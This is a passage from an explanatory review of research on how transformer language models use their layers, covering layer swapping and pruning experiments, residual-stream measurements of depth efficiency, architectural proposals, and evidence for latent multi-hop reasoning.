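| Parallel, looped | All layers get the same input; their average output goes back in as the next input, three times over |
| Random order | Each layer runs once, in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | Each layer runs once, from last to first |
| Parallel | All layers get the same input, and their average output goes on to the final layers |
| Skip | The middle layers do not run |
| Repeat | A copy of the centre layer takes the place of every middle layer |

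Repeating the centre layer did the most damage by far, which suggests that the middle layers do different things. But Sun and colleagues found that the copies push the residual stream away from anything the later layers received in training, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar input.

Skipping layers did more damage than running them in the wrong order, so a misplaced layer still contributes something useful. But order matters somewhat. Shuffling the layers randomly did less damage than reversing them, and a random shuffle keeps, on average, half of all pairs of layers in their original order, while a reversal keeps none.

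Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line. They suggest that looping helps because some painters can add their part only after others have finished theirs, as when one paints the wheels after another has painted the car. That would be a serial dependency. But averaging the outputs of ten layers probably shrinks each layer's addition to a tenth of its normal size, so looping may help simply because repeating the average restores the total. This would also explain why the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

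The results carried over to Mistral 7B but less well to Pythia 6.9B, which was more sensitive to changes, especially in layer order.

### Cutting out the deeper layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, wanted to know how many layers a model can lose permanently. They reasoned that a block of layers is safe to remove if the stream leaves it pointing in nearly the same direction as it entered. For a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the two:

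$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

They then cut the block with the smallest $d$, which was usually deep in the model but never at the very end. After each cut, they could "heal" the model with a little more training on ordinary web text.

They tested this on models with 32 to 80 layers, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy held nearly steady as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened after they removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. In the healed models, the error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

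Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallower layers store knowledge while the deeper ones matter for harder computations. The healed models' success is weak evidence about how the originals worked, because the extra training changes the remaining layers. It shows that a shorter model can learn the task with little additional training, but the original may still have been using the removed layers.

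### Which tasks suffer most

Performance on mathematics suffers most consistently. When Sun and colleagues ran middle layers in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. In one example, the parallel version of Llama 2 7B chose the right steps for adding up a clothing bill but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × $42 as $142. Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning harmed Llama 2 70B on GSM8K. Answer length doesn't seem to be the reason, because MMLU accuracy held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first.

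Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, traced some of these failures to single layers. They removed one layer at a time from versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Summarization scores mostly changed little, but maths and coding scores dropped sharply at certain layers, which differed from model to model. To separate arithmetic from long reasoning, they gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama caused large drops even on this test. Removing layer 23 of Qwen led to many more unbalanced parentheses in its code.

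These results are some of the best evidence that particular layers do particular jobs. If removing a layer had only given later layers an unfamiliar input, summaries would probably have suffered too. Shrestha and colleagues also tried to repair more heavily pruned models by training them on the unpruned models' own solutions to GSM8K problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

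Sun and colleagues conclude that layer order matters more for mathematics and reasoning than for tasks they call "semantic", but the evidence for this division is mixed. They count HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, as semantic. Gromov and colleagues classify it as a reasoning benchmark and found that any pruning hurt performance on it.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer's whole activation with another's in three small models they had trained on logic puzzles. Layers were easier to swap on rules of the form "all X are Y" than on "if X then Y". The tolerance of middle layers to swapping isn't universal, because they were the hardest to replace in GPT-2 and Gemma. In a DeepSeek model, the layers became more interchangeable with depth.

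### Two tests of interchangeability

Two researchers can also disagree about whether the same two layers are interchangeable because they define the word differently. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, separates two tests. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with the other's, so one layer runs twice and the other is gone. Interchange swaps the positions of the two layers, and both still run. Garcia scores each test by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. Either layer can replace the other, so the replacement score is the higher of the two divergences.

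Garcia ran the replacement test on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. The most interchangeable pair was layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0), with a divergence of 0.036. Eighteen pairs had a divergence under 0.05 and 98 had one under 0.10, and the closest pairs clustered in layers 4 to 8. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2.0. Layers 4 and 5 were still not fully redundant, since removing layer 5 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.1%. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 together raised it by 22.3%, more than the sum of their separate increases, which was about 17%.

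The replacement and interchange tests roughly agree for GPT-2 Medium but not for Qwen3 8B, where none of 102 pairs of nearby layers scored below 0.10 on replacement but 18 did on interchange. This difference affects which layers look safe to prune. When Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3 8B, perplexity rose by 10.2% if interchange scores guided the choice and by 48.1% if replacement scores did. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by about 40% with either method.

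The two tests match different parts of the definition of a stage. Interchange tests whether order matters, and replacement tests whether a layer's operation is distinctive. Many neighbouring layers in Qwen3 8B therefore seem to do different jobs that can run in either order. Garcia also found that the gap between the two tests grew during training in two Pythia models, in one case from 0.03 to 0.40, which suggests that layers become more specialised as a model learns.

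However, layers that work in either order may not work in parallel. Suppose two layers each double the same number. Starting from 1, they give 4 in either order. If both read the original 1, each adds 1, and the result is 3. The second layer depends on the first, but swapping them would not show that dependence. This may be one reason why Llama 2 did worse in the experiments with its layers in parallel than in reverse order.

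### How much tolerance proves

The deletion results are strong evidence against the view that each transformer layer produces something the next one needs, but much weaker evidence against the view that broad bands of layers act as stages. If 20 middle layers all refine the same estimate, removing one loses only a small part of the refinement and swapping two has little effect, but the model still needs the band as a whole. The performance of the Llama 2 models collapsed suddenly after they lost about half of their layers, which fits this account, though any network will fail if enough of it is removed.

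A better test of the bands would be to run a later one before an earlier one. Reversing the middle layers of Llama 2 7B does roughly this, because it puts much of prediction ensembling before feature engineering if the boundary between them is near the midpoint. Performance fell gradually, which is some evidence that the two bands do not depend strictly on each other, at least on the less demanding tasks.

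Deletion can also make a layer look less important than it is. Lad and colleagues point to self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. Suppose layer 10 normally adds 3 points to the right token's score and layer 20 adds 1. If layer 20 adds 3 when layer 10 is missing, the score drops by only 1, and a researcher would credit layer 10 with a third of its real contribution. A layer that matters only for arithmetic will also seem almost useless if its effect is averaged over many tokens of mostly ordinary prose.

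In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the later layers directly. Working mainly with Qwen3 8B on GSM8K problems, they subtracted what one layer had added to the residual stream from the input of a single later layer, and measured how much that later layer's own output changed. Subtracting the work of middle layers caused the largest changes, which suggests that later layers use what the middle layers produce, even though models often still work without any one of them. But a layer's output can change either because the layer is compensating for the missing input or because it is failing without it. Their evidence from attention heads is firmer. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the heads that, by their measure, do most to combine information, which are concentrated in the middle layers, lowered accuracy more than removing heads at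 random.

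## Whether a deeper model computes more steps

Deeper language models tend to perform better. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 models on a public leaderboard and found that the number of layers predicted a model's score even after controlling for width. The extra layers might let the model build longer chains of results, with layer 60, for example, using a result from layer 50. Or they might do the same work as a shallower model's layers, but in smaller steps. The deeper model would have more stages only if it built longer chains.

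Deleting a layer and checking the final answer can't show whether later layers use its output, because a layer can also improve the answer directly. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured how layers affect one another. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and used ten GSM8K maths problems for most measurements. They chose maths because removing layers reduces performance most on it.

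### How much each layer adds, and in which direction

Let $u_\ell$ be everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues first compared its length with the length of the stream it joins:

$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell\rVert}{\lVert x^{(\ell-1)}\rVert}$$

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

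They also measured the cosine between $u_\ell$ and the stream. A positive cosine means the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative one means it erases some of it, and one near zero means it adds something in a new direction. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative in the rest of the first half. Around the middle it abruptly turned positive, and it stayed mostly positive in the later layers.

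Csordás and colleagues caution that a layer can do several of these things at once. Suppose a layer adds a vector with length 1 along the stream and length 3 in a new, orthogonal direction. Its cosine with the stream is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, which looks like strengthening even though nine-tenths of the vector's squared length is new. The sign flip is therefore good evidence that something changes midway through the network, but weaker evidence that the later layers add nothing new.

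### Skipping a layer and watching the others

The most informative experiment skips a layer $s$ and measures how much each later layer's contribution changes:

$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar{u}_\ell\rVert}{\lVert u_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $\bar{u}_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds when layer $s$ is missing. A score of 0 means layer $\ell$ adds the same vector with or without layer $s$, and a score of 1 means the change is as large as the contribution itself. The score is close to a direct measure of serial dependency, which *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) calls coordination between layers.

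In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers affected the model's final probabilities about as much as the early ones did. The late layers therefore seem to contribute to the answer largely independently of each other, which puts them near the aggregate end of the scale from sandpiles to clocks.

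In iterative refinement as Greff and colleagues describe it, each layer corrects the estimate it receives, so it should add something different when an earlier correction is missing. Llama's late layers mostly add the same thing either way, so they don't quite fit that description, and "many small independent contributions" may be a better one.

Csordás and colleagues then tested whether later tokens use a layer's results. They chose a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had barely any effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because what layer 70 adds at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in layers 71 to 80. But layer 45 still has 35 layers above it that could use its output, so the shrinking number of remaining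 layers can't explain why the effect nearly vanishes from the middle onwards.

The logit lens's predictions began to converge on the model's final ones at about the depth where the other measurements changed. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly adjusts the probabilities for the current token. They consider this wasteful, since only the few most likely tokens matter for most tasks.

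Csordás and colleagues reported the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case some late layers matter only occasionally. This makes the low scores more convincing, because no token in the sample showed a strong dependence, but a high score could come from a single odd token. The sample is also only ten problems of one kind, so it could easily miss a mechanism that the model rarely uses. The score measures the length of a change rather than its importance, so a change of only 5% in layer 60 might still contain the result of a subproblem.

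### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in steps needs the 7 before it can double it, so the 2 should stay relevant until a later layer than the 3 and the 4. Csordás and colleagues tested this by erasing one token's stream after a given layer, replacing it with an average stream, and checking whether the answer's probabilities changed. In the arithmetic example they ran through Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered equally until about the middle layer, and erasing them after that had little effect. Numbers for later steps did not stay relevant for longer. A two-hop factual question gave a less clear pattern, but erasing tokens in the second half of the layers again had little effect.

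This is weaker evidence against composition than it seems, because some long calculations don't need many sequential steps. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs, and then adding the results in pairs, takes three rounds. A network that used the second method would treat all eight numbers alike in its early layers.

For a broader test, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score. If $e_\ell$ is the average effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later layers at future tokens, the score is

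$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. In a four-layer model with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. With the importances reversed, it is 3. The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems, or with the number of hops on MQuAKE, a set of chained factual questions. Each test used 20 problems per difficulty level or number of hops. The Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

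However, the depth score may be too blunt to detect a modest increase. If the first 40 layers of a model matter equally and the rest don't matter, the score is 20.5. If a harder problem also used the next five layers equally, the score would rise only to 23, which might be hard to see in 20 examples. A harder problem also doesn't necessarily make each token harder to compute. A worked solution to a MATH problem includes its intermediate results, so each new token may need only a step or two of computation, however long the solution is. Csordás and colleagues make a related point about chain of thought, in which the model puts intermediate results into the text instead of holding them in its residual stream.

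### Matching a small model to a large one

If a larger model's extra layers do new kinds of work, a smaller model's activations should not predict the activations in those layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's and measured the error relative to the norm of the larger model's stream. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway up each model. They take this as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

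The result suggests that both models go through similar changes in a similar order. But the best match at each depth can still be poor, and a new computation might occupy only a few directions of the stream, which would add little to the error. The experiment also covered only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 days of GPU time.

### Evidence within the paper for longer chains

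Some of the paper's other results support the idea that transformers can use depth to build on earlier results. One test, which Zhang and colleagues later used, subtracts a layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer. Most pairs of layers barely interacted, but a few interacted strongly, including some that were some distance apart. When the test was limited to effects on future tokens, the strong pairs resembled mechanisms such as induction heads. Llama therefore does have serial dependencies, but they are between particular layers, and a general measure of the whole stack can easily miss them. Zhang and colleagues also report that later layers in a Llama model reuse information from intermediate ones.

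Qwen 3 32B only partly fit the pattern. Its late layers still mattered less for predictions at future tokens, but their contributions to the stream did not shrink as Llama's did. Up to about layer 40, layers seemed to collect information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens. After that, layers used what the earlier ones had collected, and a single layer moved most of it between tokens. This looks more like two stages with a handover between them than a gradual decline.

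The most direct counter-evidence comes from models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic, with one version predicting all the text and another only the answers. The version trained on all the text left much of its second half unused, as Llama did, while the answers-only version used more of its layers. In all the models trained from scratch, including one that reuses the same weights at successive depths, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. On a test with longer multiplication and division problems, the standard transformer was 48% accurate when trained only on answers and 41% when trained on all the text.

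One explanation is that a language model spends many of its layers matching the probabilities of text that can't be predicted exactly, such as the numbers in a question. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic didn't undo this. Csordás and colleagues found that deeper layers became more important only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. However, the comparison of models trained from scratch relies on judging the erasure results for a few problems by eye.

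### Tests on other models

The published version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds the OLMo 2 models and reports the same overall pattern. The pattern may not be specific to text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar tests on 26 models of protein sequences, in which a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation while the others made small refinements.

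Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked at whether the balance changes with a model's size. They marked the depth at which a model switches from computing to refining in three ways: where the average cosine turns positive, where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final top five. These are the results on HellaSwag, as a share of each model's layers:

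| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Lens divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share of refining layers is roughly stable by the cosine measure, so larger models have more refining layers as well as more computing ones. But the measures give widely different starting points for refinement. In the 32B model, nearly a third of the layers are refining layers by the cosine measure, but almost none are by the lens measures. Hu and colleagues describe the lens measures as somewhat unstable.

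They found no clear increase as tasks got harder, from HellaSwag to school maths to competition maths. They also found no clear increase in models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. This suggests that such models improve by writing longer chains of thought rather than by doing more computation per token.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* challenges the finding on difficulty, arguing that earlier tests defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Its test uses short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by a question about how two people are related. The answer is always one token, and difficulty is the number of relations, from two to ten, that the model must combine. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several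 layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on these stories had the clearest effect, making accuracy on longer ones rise at later layers. But those models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in their training. Models with only a light update to their attention weights kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but in the lens results their accuracy on longer stories did not rise later. A model that has to predict all kinds of text may be less able to devote its layers to one kind of calculation, which fits Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic results.

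### How similar layers look when a stream accumulates

A further complication is that some of these measurements would come out low in almost any residual network. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, propose a measure of how many distinct states the stream passes through. (Hu and colleagues use "effective depth" for something else, the layer at which refining begins.) For a model with $L$ layers, it is

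$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the streams after layers $i$ and $j$. This is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs, counting each stream's similarity of 1 with itself. If all the streams are identical, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1, and if they have nothing in common, it is $L$.

Now suppose that every layer adds something entirely unrelated to what the others add. The stream after layer 31 is then the sum of 31 equal contributions, 30 of which it shares with the stream after layer 30, and the similarity between the two is 30/31. Gahtan and colleagues prove that in this case

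$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is always below 2. A 64-layer model whose layers all did completely different things would therefore have an effective depth of about 1.97.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 passages each. Fifteen fell below this reference value, by 20–44%, mostly because different layers' contributions were correlated. But networks with random weights gave about the same values as trained ones, so the low numbers come largely from the way the stream accumulates. Gahtan and colleagues say that a low value does not mean that layers are unused, and that the measure is a poor guide to which layers to remove.

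This is a reason not to read too much into the similarity between neighbouring streams or the small relative size of late contributions. It is a weaker objection to the skipping experiments, which compare what a layer adds in two runs of the same model rather than two accumulated streams.

### Why late layers might contribute little

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that weak late layers are largely a consequence of the stream's growing length. Suppose that the stream starts with length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After $\ell$ layers, its length is $\sqrt{1+\ell}$, and each new addition turns it less:

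| Layer | Length of the stream it receives | How far its addition turns the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 27° |
| 25 | 5 | 11° |
| 64 | 8 | 7° |

Late layers could compensate by adding longer vectors, but most training discourages this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Most models also rescale the stream before each layer, so a layer's output doesn't depend on the stream's length. If two tokens' streams point the same way but have lengths 10 and 100, the layer adds the same vector to both. If that vector has length 5 and is at right angles to the streams, it turns the shorter one by 27° and the longer one by only 3°.

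Growth might also explain why late layers seem independent of each other. If layer 50 barely changes the stream's direction, removing it barely changes what layer 60 receives, regardless of what layer 60 does. Growth alone doesn't explain the shape of the Llama results, because the angle in this calculation shrinks smoothly from the first layer, while Llama's relative contributions stay steady for half the stack and then fall sharply.

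Figliolia and Millidge tested the account by building a network that keeps the stream's length separate from its direction, so that length can't weaken a layer's effect. They trained models of 18 to 40 layers with the same number of parameters. The new design had a lower training loss than ordinary models at every depth, with the largest advantage at 40 layers. The total angle the stream turned through grew about linearly with depth, whereas in ordinary models it levelled off. This is good evidence that growth in the stream's length wastes some capacity. It doesn't show that the deeper layers build on each other's results, because many unrelated additions can also turn the stream a long way.

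Srivastava and Kanan (2026) dispute that growth is the problem. In *LayerRoPE*, they found across 16 pretrained models that the learned weights in the rescaling step change steadily with depth, which they interpret as a code for each layer's position in the stack. Their design uses such a code to reduce what each layer reads and amplify what it writes, which makes the stream grow even more. With this design, loss kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers, while ordinary models stopped improving after 256. The two proposals may be more similar than they seem, because both control how strongly each layer writes relative to the stream.

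Training may matter as well as design. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links weak late layers to growing variance in the residual stream and finds that sparser computation reduces that variance, though it describes its theorems as only qualitative. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their layers more effectively when researchers add layers gradually during training.

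*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison, and uses the skipping score from Csordás and colleagues. The team trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, in shapes from shallow and wide to deep and narrow. In 32-layer models, they counted the pairs of layers in the last three-quarters of the stack that scored above 0.45. Only about 1% of pairs did so in the standard design, and changing the normalisation made little difference. The share was 7% with hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several that mix, and 16% with full attention residuals, which let each layer weight the output of every earlier layer.

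These two designs also gained from depth. With the parameter count fixed, the standard model's loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782 as it went from 16 to 32 layers, while the loss with full attention residuals fell from 2.751 to 2.718. So the weak late layers in Llama are probably partly due to its architecture rather than an inevitable result of stacking layers. However, the models are small, and the 0.45 threshold is arbitrary.

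Some large models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, use related designs, so results from Llama may not apply to them. The benefits of these designs may not fully carry over to large models either. Wang and colleagues found that a lower-overhead version of attention residuals, set up as in Kimi K3, did best at 20 layers and got worse with more. In the 32-layer version, the first eight layers kept reading the original embedding and made almost no use of one another's output.

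## Questions that chain two or more facts

Csordás and colleagues found little dependence among Llama's late layers, but ordinary text may seldom call for a long chain of dependent steps. A more direct test is a question that seems to require such a chain, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas". The model needs Texas before it can look up Austin. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate answer, here Texas, the bridge entity. The hop that finds Austin must therefore happen deeper in the stack than the one that finds Texas. (The closest they could get is a single layer whose attention finds Texas and whose MLP then finds Austin.)

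The model has to answer without writing out any steps. Researchers call this latent reasoning. If the model first wrote "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" would enter the stack at layer 1, and the same layers could do both lookups.

The model must also lack a shortcut. "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear in the same texts, so a model could answer the two-hop question in a single hop, producing "Austin" by association without ever representing Texas. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is about such shortcuts.

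### Finding the bridge entity

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both hops in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without its link to the performer ("The spouse of Imagine is").

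To read the residual stream they used Patchscopes. This method copies the stream at one token and layer into a second prompt, which gets the model to describe whatever the copied vector represents. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector counts as encoding him. They applied it to the last token of "Imagine" and to the last token of the whole question. For questions that the models answered correctly, the average depths at which each name first appeared were:

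| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at "Imagine" | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity came first in all six models, though in Llama 3 70B the gap was less than four of the 80 layers. Patchscopes detected it in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions, so the models may have reached some answers another way.

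The bridge entity appears at one token and the answer at another, so attention must carry information between them. Biran and colleagues tested for this transfer by blocking attention between the two tokens across seven layers at a time, and by checking whether the bridge entity showed up at the last token. At least one test found evidence of transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, usually in the middle layers. This count is lenient because only the blocking experiment shows that the model needed the information.

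### Back-patching

Models often fail a two-hop question even when they can answer each hop separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that these models find the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) too late, when the remaining layers don't hold the fact needed for the second hop. They tested this with back-patching, which takes a token's residual stream after a late layer, inserts it at the same token in an earlier layer, and runs the rest of the model again. If the bridge entity is John Lennon and the model finds him at layer 15, back-patching might send that information through layers 8 to 14 again, where the fact about his wife may be stored.

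Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so each question had hundreds of chances. The result shows that the model often has the information it needs to answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed because the bridge entity appeared too late. The bridge entity did appear later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models (at layer 11.9 rather than 8.9 in Llama 3 8B), but it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

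### Why the second hop might fail

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided shortcuts by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. They generated 2,000 entities, gave each 20 random relations to others, and trained the model on all these facts plus some of the two-hop conclusions that follow from them. Because the facts were random, the model could not guess a conclusion from general knowledge.

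After about 14,000 training steps the model had learned nearly all of its training examples, but its accuracy on new conclusions had never passed 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new conclusions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

To find which states the model used, they then changed one word of the question, recorded the stream at a given token and layer, inserted that state into a run on the original question, and counted how often the prediction changed. The layers below layer 5 retrieved the bridge entity, and the layers above it used that entity to retrieve the answer. The stored bridge entity had very little influence on the answer when the model had only memorised its examples, but its influence grew during the long second phase of training. In this network, the lower and upper layers are stages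 in the demanding sense, since the upper layers need what the lower layers produce.

The same mechanism failed completely on questions that chained facts the model had seen only individually in training. These held-back facts made up 5% of the total, and the model learned them but could not combine them, even after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second hop, and the model isn't trained to store that copy if the fact never appears in that hop. Sharing weights between layers, so that one copy could serve both hops, improved accuracy. The need for a second copy could also explain why earlier tests on pretrained models found substantial evidence for the first hop but much less for the second.

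Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a related limit in large pretrained models. After fine-tuning on invented facts, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two of those facts, but could combine one with a real fact from their original training. A shortage of layers is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

### Swapping Texas for another state

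The experiments on the Dallas question give the most direct evidence that a pretrained model uses the bridge entity. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced this question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a sparse stand-in for the model's MLPs to find which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and added features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they added features for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta".

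An association between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The later layers took the state as an input and returned its capital. This is the kind of evidence that productive continuity requires, but it comes from a handful of related prompts. The tracing also found a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a chain and a shortcut at the same time.

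### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If models always worked through a chain one hop at a time, each entity in the chain should appear at a later layer than the one before. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J 6B on MQuAKE, whose questions have up to four hops. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop. They then ran Patchscopes at the last token of the subject (the entity the chain starts from) and at the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity's name appeared.

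The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.61 | layer 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | layer 4.08 | layer 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | layer 5.61 | layer 4.24 | 69.8% |

On four-hop questions, the final answer became decodable at an earlier layer than even the first bridge entity, the reverse of what a strict chain predicts. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It doesn't occur in two-hop questions on average, which may be why earlier studies missed it, but it does occur in more than a third of individual two-hop questions. The percentages cover only questions where both the bridge entity and the answer could be decoded, including 116 four-hop questions.

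Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls and extracts instead of working through the hops in order. In the shallow layers, MLPs recall many related facts at once. They do this at the subject, but also at the last token, where the model has already seen the whole question and can activate a plausible answer without finding the bridge entities. Attention in the deep layers then picks out the most relevant of these facts. They write the probability of the answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over possible routes $\pi$:

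$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.7 and gives the right answer with probability 0.9, while direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and is right with probability 0.4. The overall probability of a right answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. An experimenter who looked only for the strongest route would see an orderly chain and miss the contribution of direct recall. The Dallas tracing found two routes, which fits this picture well. But Liu and colleagues did not estimate the weights, so the equation restates their proposal and does not test it.

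### Does the model use the early answer?

An early answer counts against a chain only if the model uses it, and the evidence for inversion is fairly weak on this point. To test for use, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's embedding and ran the model to get a damaged version of every later state. They then inserted one damaged state at a time into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, damaging early states at the last few tokens lowered that probability more than damaging states at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, damaging those early states lowered it much less than damaging states at the subject.

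Llama 3 8B is also the model with the inversion. In GPT-J, the final answer to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.47 on average, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.37. So Llama 3 8B seems to rely little on its surprisingly early answer signals, while GPT-J relies on such signals more and shows the expected order on average. Liu and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that weaker models depend more on something like intuition. That may be right, but two models are too few to establish it.

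The readings are also noisy. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text from shallow layers, and that this text may happen to include a common country or city. Using the earliest layer where a name appears makes the problem worse. If a name turned up by accident in 7% of the generated texts, then with three texts per layer it would appear at about one layer in five. Its first appearance would be at around layer 5 on average, whatever the model was computing.

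To deal with this, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of generated texts that least resembled the question. When they applied this filter across the whole dataset, the final answer to Llama's four-hop questions appeared at layer 5.76 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.93, so the gap almost vanished. When they filtered each question separately, the gap was wider, with the answer at layer 5.10 and the bridge entity at 5.88. The early readings are probably not pure noise, because later entities in the chain appeared less often when the model got the whole question wrong. But the questions it gets right may also be the ones with common answers, which are the most likely to appear by chance.

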